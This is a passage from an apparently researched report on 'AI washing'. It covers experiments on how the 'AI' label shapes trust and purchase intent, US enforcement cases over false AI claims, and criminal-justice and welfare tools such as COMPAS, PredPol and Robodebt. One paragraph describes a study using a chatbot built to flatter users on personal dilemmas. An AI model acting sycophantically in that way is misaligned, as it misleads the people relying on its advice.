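Langer and colleagues also measured procedural justice, using seven questions on topics such as bias and the chance to appeal, and found that the term used made no difference. They had measured fairness and trust with one question each, so the effects may depend partly on how the questions are asked. They excluded participants who could not recall the term they had seen, though a newspaper reader might well forget it. Both experiments also predate ChatGPT. If the public now equates AI with chatbots, as Luccioni and LaCroix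 believe, the same terms could produce different results today.

### Higher hopes, same behavior

A change in ratings matters more if people also act differently. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary office mouse and had them click on targets of various sizes. In one round they told the students that predictive AI was steadying the cursor, and in another that AI was adapting the cursor to signals from a sensor on the student's hand. Both claims were false, and no student suspected it.

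Before each round the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other setups. The average was 3.61 out of 7 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each fake AI, a difference of more than one and a half standard deviations. Their combined score for speed and accuracy barely changed, from 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse to 5.57 and 5.60 with the fake AIs. Error rates, perceived workload and usability did not differ reliably either, although some students described the "predictive" mouse as smoother.

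The result is a fairly clear case of AI washing that raised hopes and had no other effect. But the students heard a detailed technical story that included a staged setup error, so the word "AI" was not the only thing that raised their hopes. Von Felten and colleagues cite Langer's study as evidence that "AI" sounds more competent than "computer", but "computer" had the highest competence score of all ten terms in that study, at 4.23.

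Leffrang and Mueller (2023), in *AI Washing*, studied decisions closer to those a forecaster or loan officer makes. They paid people to make numerical estimates with advice, and varied the adviser's label. Participants followed a human adviser more when the label suggested more expertise, although the advice was the same. Calling a simple statistical model "AI" changed participants' reported opinions of it but not how much they used its advice.

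*Preventing algorithm aversion* provides some evidence on the other side. In its five paid studies on financial and healthcare tasks, with 1,167 participants, people used an algorithm more when it carried a "learning" label. Unlike a merely fashionable name, that label tells users that the algorithm's predictions improve over time. If they do, relying on the algorithm more may be sensible, and a seller who hid the learning would be withholding useful information.

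Shoppers seem less impressed by the word than the students were. Fortune (2024) describes experiments in which about 200 people considered products and services labeled either "AI-powered" or "high tech", and intention to buy was lower with "AI" in every case. According to Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), one test used descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the term. The researchers attribute the drop to lower emotional trust. The experiments measured stated intentions, and a shopper in a store would also see the price.

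If customers dislike the label, companies have a reason to hide their use of AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, tested how customers react when they learn whether a company told the truth about using AI. They showed each of 401 Americans one of four scenarios in which an invented health insurer claimed or denied using AI and turned out to be either truthful or lying. Participants viewed an insurer that had falsely denied using AI less favorably than one that had truthfully denied it, and their sense of betrayal explained the difference. Falsely claiming to use AI did no measurable harm to the insurer's standing. Customers may regard such a false claim as ordinary advertising, which would leave little but regulators to discourage it.

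### Danger, regulation and blame

Langer and colleagues found that "AI" makes software sound more human. If that impression is what frightens people, describing AI in human terms should worry them more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans, most of whom read articles about language models or recommendation systems. The human-like version said, for example, that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Both versions used the word "AI", so the study tested the language around the label.

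Before and after reading, participants answered questions on whether humans might lose control of AI, whether safety testing works, whether AI will replace workers, and whether it is good for society. They also read about small and large harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility. The researchers analyzed 13 outcomes with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Combining the data for both technologies, they found evidence that human-like language had little or no effect on 12 outcomes, and the result for the other was inconclusive.

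A separate group of 97 participants read articles warning that AI could cause catastrophe. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for a change. They also became less confident in safety testing, but that result is less reliable because the questions on testing differed before and after the reading. Even these articles changed participants' views on how responsible users and developers are for harms very little. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, but allow that small effects could build up over years of exposure.

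That is the closest these experiments come to measuring blame after an accident. None of them described the same accident twice, once with "AI" and once with "a computer program", and asked who was at fault. Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that talk of "rogue" agents excuses companies therefore remains untested, although Hou's results are weak evidence against it.

Evidence on support for regulation is also indirect. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a survey of 1,099 American adults to study how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Everyone answered questions about AI, so the survey cannot isolate the word's effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) randomly assigned 3,861 people to conditions, but the label marked a news article about a policy as AI-generated. Readers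 thought the labeled article was less accurate, but their support for the policy changed by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale, well within chance.

The AI label can also fail to change people's judgment because it tells them nothing new. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A notice that the chatbot was AI changed no perception by more than 0.08 standard deviations. A notice that it was sycophantic lowered moral trust by a small but detectable 0.18 standard deviations.

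### What investors paid for a name

Investors react to names even with real money at stake. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that took Internet-style names during the dotcom boom. Their shares gained about 74% more than would normally be expected over the ten days around the announcement of the new name. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the Internet, and the study found no sign that it faded afterwards.

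The name changes are a natural experiment only in a loose sense, since companies chose whether and when to make them, and a firm might do so just as its prospects improve. Comparing firms with different levels of Internet business helps to answer that objection, but Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, found that prices rose significantly more when a ".com" name came with other strategic changes. Investors apparently paid for the name and paid extra when there was evidence that it reflected a real change in the company.

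The evidence on AI name changes is so far more anecdotal. Reuters' *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years* (2026) reports that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose more than six-fold when it announced that it was becoming NewBird AI. Allbirds was also moving into AI computing, so investors were reacting to a new business as well as a new name. The social media firm Myseum, whose shares rose almost 150% after it added "AI" to its name, is closer to the dotcom pattern. Both companies made the news because their shares soared, so they can't show what usually happens.

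Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching* suggests another cause. JPMorgan analysts had noticed a revival of meme stocks, which small investors buy largely because they are popular online, and linked it to a change in a rule that had required active day traders to hold $25,000. If so, the new name may only have attracted money that speculators were already keen to gamble.

### Researchers, officials and the people nobody has tested

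People who write rules about AI also have to decide what counts as AI. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues asked 98 AI researchers whether six technologies were AI, without giving them a definition. Of the 98, 93% said yes for Siri, 80% for automated license-plate readers, 74% for software that compares police booking photos and 60% for the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Only 11% said yes for an infrared camera, and nobody did for binoculars, which the team had included as a check.

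In the team's earlier work on municipal technology, city employees had not counted the plate readers or the photo software as AI. If a city passed a rule on "AI" without defining the term, the employees running its plate readers might honestly conclude that the rule did not apply to them.

The team also compared researchers' definitions with 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019. Of the documents' definitions, 57% compared AI with human thought or behavior. In another survey, which had 86 respondents, 65% of researchers preferred a definition based on reasoning or acting correctly toward a goal. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Krafft and colleagues worry that definitions based on human comparisons lead policymakers to focus on hypothetical machines rather than systems already in use. They did not test this, and South Korea's AI Basic Act is a counterexample,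 because it defines AI by human abilities and still covers loan screening.

These surveys record what experts and officials call AI, not how the label affects their judgment of a particular system. None of the experiments included intelligence analysts, legislators or military commanders, and no published study seems to have shown such professionals the same system under two names. The results come from students, shoppers and paid online participants, who mostly read short descriptions with little at stake.

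It is unclear how far those results apply to analysts and legislators. Langer and colleagues expect a name to have less effect when people learn how a system was tested, for instance that it was right in 95% of cases. If so, the name should affect an analyst with a technical file less than a volunteer who has read one sentence. But a legislator may know little more than the volunteer, and an analyst may choose which files to open by their titles. An experiment could test both possibilities for analysts by giving them case files that call the same software "AI" in some and "a computer program" in others, then recording which files they open and how dangerous they rate each system.

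## Enforcement records on false AI claims in finance and consumer markets

Von Felten and colleagues knew that the AI steering their students' mouse was fake because they had invented it. Finding out whether a company's AI is fake usually requires reading its internal messages, which few people outside government can demand. US regulators have done so in several cases and published accounts of what the software actually did. Some of these accounts are findings that a company accepted without admitting them, and others are accusations that no court has yet tested.

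### Buying shares in AI

In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first cases over AI washing, the practice of overstating or inventing AI to win customers or investors. One was against Delphia, a Toronto investment firm that claimed to use its clients' data to "make our artificial intelligence smarter" and spot winning companies early. According to the SEC (2024), Delphia did not have the AI and machine learning capabilities it claimed. Thomson Reuters reports that Delphia admitted to SEC staff in July 2021 that it had never used client data or built an algorithm to do so. Delphia then appointed a compliance manager and hired two consulting firms, but kept making some of the claims until August 2023.

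The other firm, Global Predictions of San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found these claims false or misleading too, but did not explain in its announcement what produced the forecasts. The firm may have had no AI, or less than it implied.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a drive-through ordering system, Presto Voice, that did use AI, in the form of speech recognition. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) describes two ways in which Presto misled investors about the product. Until September 2022, every unit in restaurants ran on a supplier's technology, which Presto's filings called "our technology". Presto then introduced its own version and claimed that it eliminated human order taking, but the software only turned the customer's speech into text. Workers in countries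 such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order.

Presto had also reported that at least 95% of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In January 2023 one executive complained to colleagues that "AI is doing NONE of the work", a slight exaggeration, since the speech recognition did some of it. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing that June, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

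The most extreme case is Nate, an app that offered to complete purchases on shopping websites. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of telling investors that Nate's "neural networks understand HTML", the language of web pages, and that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. In June 2021 an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, were entering the orders by hand. Engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and Saniger gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they should complete promptly. The Justice Department alleges that he also restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret.

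According to the indictment, as reported by Fortune (2025), Saniger bought AI technology from another company, but it never completed purchases consistently. In late 2021 Nate began using bots that worked only on particular websites, and the SEC describes them as much less advanced than the AI Saniger had advertised. This part of the case comes closest to overlabeling, since investors attributed the work of ordinary automation to neural networks. But most of the investors' money had come in by then, and it had paid for people rather than bots.

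Saniger faces one criminal count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (June 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty and that the court scheduled a status conference for November. The law firm expects the case to test the limits of liability for AI washing, which earlier settlements left unclear.

Two other cases show how ordinary these frauds can be. In June 2024, the SEC accused the founder of Joonko, a hiring startup, of fraud. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, the SEC's enforcement director at the time called it an "old school" fraud with new buzzwords. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising firm, received a prison sentence of a year and a day. The SEC accused him of fabricating results for software that supposedly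 used AI to catch fake ad views, though prosecutors treated his crime as accounting fraud.

In August 2026 the SEC took action against GenesisAI, a company whose AI label was accurate. It ran a marketplace where developers offered about 35 AI models. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026) concerns the company's forecasts, valuations and supposed partnerships. GenesisAI forecast revenue of $250 million for 2024 and took in about $40,000, mostly from an email tool. Its chief executive raised its stated value from $7.5 million to $204 million by comparing it with companies he had picked himself. More than 4,000 people invested over $5.3 million, and the SEC lists the company's focus on AI among the things that attracted them.

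David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, seems at least as concerned about companies like GenesisAI as about fake AI. On October 30, when investors were worrying about an AI bubble, he told Reuters that his main concern was accurate disclosure, "so that investors know what they're getting into" (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). The Reuters story identified no company under examination, according to *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (EconoTimes, 2026).

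| Company | What the investigators described | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | No algorithm that used client data | Investment Advisers Act and its Marketing Rule | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | Misleading claims about AI forecasts and being first | Investment Advisers Act and its Marketing Rule | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto | A supplier's AI, then speech recognition with human order takers | Securities Act, section 17(a)(2), and company reporting rules | Order to stop; no fine, partly because of its finances |
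| Nate (Saniger) | Human workers, later bots | Anti-fraud provisions of the Securities Act and Exchange Act | No verdict as of June 2026 |
| GenesisAI | A working AI marketplace with almost no revenue | Securities Act, section 17(a)(2) | Settled |

None of these laws mentions AI. The SEC could prove a violation without defining the term because the companies had made specific claims, such as a 95% completion rate, that it could check against the facts. It therefore did not have to decide in these cases whether something like a logistic regression is AI. A company that only calls its regression "AI-powered" would be harder to prosecute, because many statisticians would agree with the label and a regression would count as AI under several statutes. This gives sellers a reason to stay vague, and investors should probably worry more about the vague claims that never lead to enforcement.

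### The phones that were not listening

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a case against Cox Media Group, a large broadcaster that also sells marketing services. Starting in 2023, Cox offered small businesses a product called "Active Listening". The FTC's *Complaint* quotes Cox's claim that it could identify buyers from casual conversations near their phones, televisions and smart speakers. Cox's website said, "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI", and its salespeople asked customers where they wanted Cox to listen.

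The FTC alleges that the Active Listening service collected no voice data and used no AI to detect conversations. The agency also alleges that Cox was reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and that only a fraction of the people on them lived near the business paying for the service. MindSift, a small New Hampshire firm, supplied the service and much of the language used to sell it. 1010 Digital Works also sold it.

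According to PPC Land (2026), the final orders of August 26, 2026 require Cox to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. None admitted wrongdoing. All three must keep sales and compliance records for 20 years, including any evidence that casts doubt on their advertising claims. The formal charge concerns voice data, consent and geographic targeting, so the FTC, like the SEC, did not need to define AI.

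Cox's customers lost money, but its claim also reached people who had bought nothing. Many already suspected that their phones were eavesdropping, and Cox encouraged that suspicion. Its website, as quoted by Gizmodo, said, "It's True. Your Devices Are Listening to You". 404 Media's *Marketing Company Claims That It Actually Is Listening to Your Phone* brought the pitch to wider attention in late 2023. Cox then deleted the page and denied listening to any conversations. Eight months later, according to Techdirt (2024), 404 Media obtained another Cox sales presentation. Google dropped Cox from its partner program. PhoneArena covered the presentation under the headline *Leaked pitch deck proves that your phone is listening*, treating a sales pitch as proof.

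Politicians also took the claim seriously. In September 2024, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published *Blackburn Probes Big Tech Platforms After Cox Media Group Admits It Listens*, which announced letters to Cox, Google and Meta. The letters were worded more carefully than the title and asked for answers "if this reporting is true". The FTC did not publish its contrary account until May 2026, about two and a half years after the first report.

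This is fairly good evidence that a false claim about AI can distort how people judge danger. A senator spent time on a nonexistent surveillance system, while the real trade in personal data got less attention. But nobody measured how many people changed their minds, and the fear of being listened to was older than the product. The AI label probably mattered less than the claim to be listening, although it helped make that claim plausible.

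### What the label can cost the seller

The product Cox advertised would have been illegal if it had worked. The FTC said that collecting people's conversations without adequate consent would itself break the law, and that clicking through an app's mandatory terms is not adequate consent. A company that exaggerates what its software does may therefore face the scrutiny that the software it describes would warrant.

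A milder version of this problem arises under the EU AI Act. Suppose a vendor turned the first housing office's points card into a program and sold it as "AI that decides who gets a grant". The slogan can't bring the card within the Act's definition of AI. But under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's sales materials, and this slogan describes a high-risk use. A careful city would ask for the risk assessment and technical documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems, and the vendor would have to produce them or explain that the program isn't AI. Similarly, a lender that advertises its regression-based credit score as AI would find it awkward to claim exemption under the Commission's guidelines.

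According to EconoTimes, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended in December 2025 that companies define AI and disclose how their boards oversee it. The recommendation is not binding. If it became a rule, a company that calls ordinary software AI would have to define the term broadly enough to include that software and disclose how its board oversees it.

These costs are inferred from the rules. None of the enforcement files describes a firm that had to follow an AI law because it had mislabeled simple software. The harm to other companies is also hard to measure. A prosecutor in the Nate case, quoted by Fortune, said that this kind of deception diverts capital from legitimate startups and makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs. Both effects are plausible, but the case file contains no estimate of either.

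### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Investors in Nate lost tens of millions of dollars over several years. Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of August 1, 2012, because of a conventional program that nobody had called AI. The SEC described what happened in its October 2013 order.

Knight had a program that split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Its engineers updated the program to work with a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. To switch on the new code, they reused a flag, an internal signal that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. A technician then failed to copy the update to one of eight servers.

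When the market opened, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once it had filled the large one. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg kept sending orders after the large one was filled. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks.

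The SEC fined Knight $12 million under the market access rule, which it had adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to keep controls that limit their financial exposure and block erroneous orders. It doesn't mention AI and would apply equally to a trading system built on a neural network. Knight's staff also failed to act on 97 emails that its systems sent them before the market opened. The emails referred to Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts.

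A regulator that looked for danger only in software labeled AI would have missed Knight. The SEC's rule covered every technique, so the agency could punish the missing controls without arguing about what kind of software had failed, but the rule didn't prevent the loss. Knight is famous because its loss was so unusual, so the case doesn't show that old programs are generally more dangerous than trained models.

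### A rule that caught spreadsheets

In July 2023 the SEC, then under Gary Gensler, proposed another rule that did not depend on the word AI, and it drew criticism for its scope. The proposal concerned conflicts of interest in the use of "predictive data analytics", the term in its title. The SEC worried that a trading app might learn which messages make a customer trade more and use them to increase the broker's income at the customer's expense.

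The proposed rule covered any algorithm, model or similar process that predicts, guides or directs investors' behavior or results. A firm that used such a technology with investors would have had to look for conflicts of interest. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it to the investor.

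Critics, including SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, objected that this definition was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets and mathematical formulas. The SEC's own explanation supported their objection by including basic financial models in spreadsheets as examples of simpler covered technologies, though the SEC expected firms to need simpler checks for them. An adviser who used a spreadsheet to project a client's retirement savings might have had to evaluate and document the spreadsheet.

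Jonas Schuett advised legislators to drop the term "AI" and start from the risk. The SEC largely did so in its 2023 proposal, which was arguably still over-inclusive. The market access rule is also broad, but it works because a broker can check orders as they leave the firm, whatever produced them. Under the 2023 proposal, firms would have had to decide which of their tools were covered before they could check anything. A narrower trigger, such as software that chooses which prompts each customer sees, would still have covered the trading apps but excluded most of the spreadsheets.

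The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with 13 others from Gensler's time as chair. The agency's leadership had changed by then, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that the broad definition was the reason.

### How many false labels are there?

Enforcement records can't show how common false AI claims are. The SEC matters described above, from Delphia to GenesisAI, number seven. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 583, 456 and 348 SEC enforcement actions for fiscal years 2024 to 2026, or 1,387 in all. Seven is about 0.5% of that total, but it isn't a complete count of AI cases, and the total reflects how many cases the agency chose to bring. A drop in AI-washing cases while all enforcement is shrinking would not necessarily mean that companies had become more honest.

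The enforcement record also depends on how cases are found. Journalists questioned Nate and Cox before regulators acted, and SEC staff caught Delphia during an examination. Customers sometimes notice a problem themselves, as when a knife got past one of Evolv's AI-branded weapons scanners, but Delphia's clients could not see what was choosing the shares. Private investors also bring cases, and Corporate Compliance Insights discusses one against the real estate company Opendoor. But shareholders rarely sue unless they have lost money, so a false claim at a company whose share price keeps rising may never come to light. Some claims are hard to disprove, such as an employer's statement that it cut jobs because of AI.

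All of these cases concern companies that overstated their AI, and none involves underlabeling, such as a lender describing a trained model as ordinary statistics. That may change, because Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that Woodcock's staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. For now, we can't tell from these cases whether companies hide AI less often than they falsely claim to use it, or are just less likely to get caught hiding it.

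Changing terminology will make future cases harder to count. According to WilmerHale, the federal government now calls AI "super intelligence", and the SEC has a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, which the law firm expects to help spot anomalies and review documents faster. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. A startup that used the term for document review in a pitch to investors might need evidence to support it.

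The nearest thing to a rate of false AI claims is still the 2019 MMC Ventures survey, which started from a list of companies instead of a list of complaints. Its researchers checked each supposed AI startup and found no evidence that AI was material to what the company offered in 44% of cases. Outsiders had applied many of the labels, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies lied. It is also out of date, because a startup can now add a capable language model to its product by paying for access to one. Far more companies could therefore pass a similar check today, including some whose customers would hardly notice if the model were removed.

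## Case reports from policing and welfare-fraud control

Most of the false claims in the SEC's and FTC's files harmed investors and small businesses. When a police force or a benefits agency misunderstands its software, the harm usually falls on people who did not choose it, such as defendants, students and welfare claimants. Courts, inspectors and journalists have examined a few of these systems closely enough to establish how they worked, what people called them and what eventually stopped the harm.

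### Scores for defendants

Judges and probation officers in several American states consult COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, now called Equivant, launched it in 1998. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS has assessed more than a million people. The company keeps the formula secret, but in outline, COMPAS adds up weighted facts about a person's record and life, then ranks the total from 1 to 10 against a reference group.

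In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) note that supporters of recidivism-prediction tools credit their accuracy to "big data and advanced machine learning". They tested that claim on defendants from Broward County, Florida. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice read a few lines about each defendant and predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, one such tool. A logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions was about 67% accurate, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

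Dressel and Farid contrasted their two features with the 137 in COMPAS. Equivant, which makes COMPAS, replied that only six of the 137 feed the risk score and that the rest record needs such as drug treatment. If so, COMPAS was simpler than either its supporters or its critics had implied. Dressel and Farid's finding that untrained people predicted as accurately as COMPAS is less secure. When Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, people did worse than the algorithms when they weren't told after each case whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such feedback.

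The AI label doesn't seem to have changed how courts treated COMPAS. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his COMPAS score, and Loomis argued that the secret formula denied him due process. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges keep using COMPAS but required written warnings, including that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Loomis's objection would apply equally to a secret checklist. He could have checked his score himself if it had come from a published two-factor formula.

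The best-known complaint about COMPAS doesn't depend on the technique either. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), which shows that a score can be free of predictive bias and still fall harder on one group. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders that the score misses. The share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags is then

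FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of the people a score flags go on to reoffend and the score misses 40% of reoffenders. If 50% of one group and 40% of the other reoffend, the score wrongly flags 40% of non-reoffenders in the first group and 27% in the second. The formula doesn't depend on how the score was made, so a committee's points card would have the same problem. Courts also measure reoffending by arrests or charges, so heavier policing of one group can raise its measured reoffending rate, *p*.

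The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) does a similar job, but its risk factors are published. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) describes how researchers analyzed 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and picked the nine factors that best predicted a new crime, a new violent crime, and failure to appear in court. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Risk Factors* lists the factors, which include age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates, but not race, income or address.

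Anyone can work out a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score by hand. For the risk of a new crime, a 21-year-old with a pending charge and an earlier misdemeanor conviction gets two points for age, three for the charge and one for the conviction. The total of six converts to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The PSA's points came from data, so it is hard to say whether it is AI, but a defense lawyer can dispute a score without settling that question.

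A score of 4 can lead to different release conditions in different places. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each area must write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions such as supervision. One county might send a person with a 4 home with text reminders, while another might require weekly visits. Voters can read and debate this policy.

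The PSA is open but still controversial. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had promoted such tools, withdrew its support in 2020 because the underlying data reflect racial inequality in policing. The PSA may also have little effect. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw the score, and found that it made little difference to the judge's decisions. Both tools remain in use. Equivant still sells COMPAS, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research was still publishing instructions for the PSA in July 2026.

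### Aftershocks and metal detectors

Geolitica, known until 2021 as PredPol, sold police departments daily predictions of where and when crime was most likely. Al-Sibai, in *Study Finds That Police “Crime Predicting” AI Fails Miserably at Predicting Crimes*, compares the method to the algorithms that predict earthquake aftershocks. The comparison is accurate. In the version that PredPol's developers published, the program divides a city into squares about 150 meters wide and estimates a crime rate for each:

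rate at time t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, and each past crime, at time tᵢ, adds an amount that starts at θω and fades. With invented values of θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.03 expected crimes a day at first and about half as much a week later. The program then flags the squares with the highest rates. It is a statistical model fitted to data, so Al-Sibai's headline is defensible. But "AI" gives readers little idea that the formula mostly sends officers back to where crime was recently reported.

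The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that less than 1% of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, were right. Wired's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) reports that the analysis covered 23,631 predictions from 2018, so fewer than 237 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the reporters used only places that no officer had visited because, if police go to a flagged place and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the software was wrong or the patrol deterred the crime. Plainfield was the only one of 38 departments to provide enough records for the test.

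Those results make the predictions look nearly useless as warnings, but they don't show that the software did worse than chance. Burglaries are very rare in a given small square during one shift. If a random pick would be right 0.1% of the time, a program that was right 0.5% of the time would be five times better and still send officers to the wrong place 199 times out of 200. Leaving out the squares that police visited could also have lowered the rate, if officers tended to visit the squares where burglary was most likely.

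Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and acquired some of its patents. The Markup's *Prediction* reports that senators asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing programs. The senators defined the programs by their use rather than their technique, so a company could not avoid the request by calling its model ordinary statistics.

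Evolv used the AI label to sell its Express scanners, which look for weapons on people who walk through them. The FTC said the scanners were in more than 800 schools. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that they use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the FTC said in its complaint that Evolv had made "a very deliberate choice" to market the scanner as using AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quotes another passage that calls Evolv's distinction between its product and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metallic objects. The scanners could still have used AI, since a company can train software to interpret a metal detector's signal.

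For schools, it was more useful to know how many weapons the scanners missed. In October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife past a scanner and used it to stab another student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. Any detector that can't distinguish knives from laptops well will raise more false alarms when it is set to catch more knives, whether or not it is called AI. EFF reports that 2,749 scans in a 2024 trial on the New York subway produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. If every knife set off an alarm, about nine in ten alarms were false.

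The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the settlement, in which Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order allows Evolv to make claims about accuracy, false alarms and AI if they are not misleading and it has reliable evidence for them, although EFF wrote that the company could no longer make such claims and asked what it had left to sell. Only one of the ten topics listed in the order mentions AI, and the FTC could have applied the restrictions on the other nine to the seller of an ordinary metal detector.

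The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, which Evolv estimated could affect about 237 of its 5,323 installed scanners, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. Investors also sued, and in April 2026 they asked a court for initial approval of a $15 million settlement, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that Evolv nonetheless added 70 customers in the second quarter, and still describes its products as "AI-powered".

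### Debts and home visits from simple arithmetic

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a program that relied mostly on subtraction and division to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare claimants. Its official names included Online Compliance Intervention, but the public called it Robodebt. The program compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people had reported to the benefits agency. When the figures differed, the agency asked the person to explain. If the person didn't supply payslips or similar evidence, the program could spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

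Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights. She correctly reported no income while claiming and received the full payment of about A$528 a fortnight, or A$6,864 in all. Because her yearly income was A$26,000, the program assumed she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

Under a simplified version of the income test at the time, a claimant lost 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254 a fortnight, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. The invented earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would have cut her payment by 0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 746 = A$522.60. Over 13 fortnights, the debt comes to A$6,793.80, almost everything she had received, although she owed nothing.

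If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, the same calculation would have been correct. A test on people with steady jobs would therefore have found no errors, but people who claim unemployment benefits have often just lost a job or work irregular hours.

The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. In a 2019 Federal Court case, it conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it later agreed to refunds and compensation, including another A$475 million in 2025. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

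The commission traced the failure to people's decisions. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging by itself would not be lawful without new legislation, but officials went ahead anyway. They also made claimants responsible for disproving the debts, work that staff had previously done by contacting employers. If people had blamed an AI, they might have looked for biased training data that did not exist and paid less attention to the decision to ignore legal advice. The "robo" in the nickname did not stop the commission from naming those responsible, and it may have helped draw attention to the lack of human checks, though nobody has measured that.

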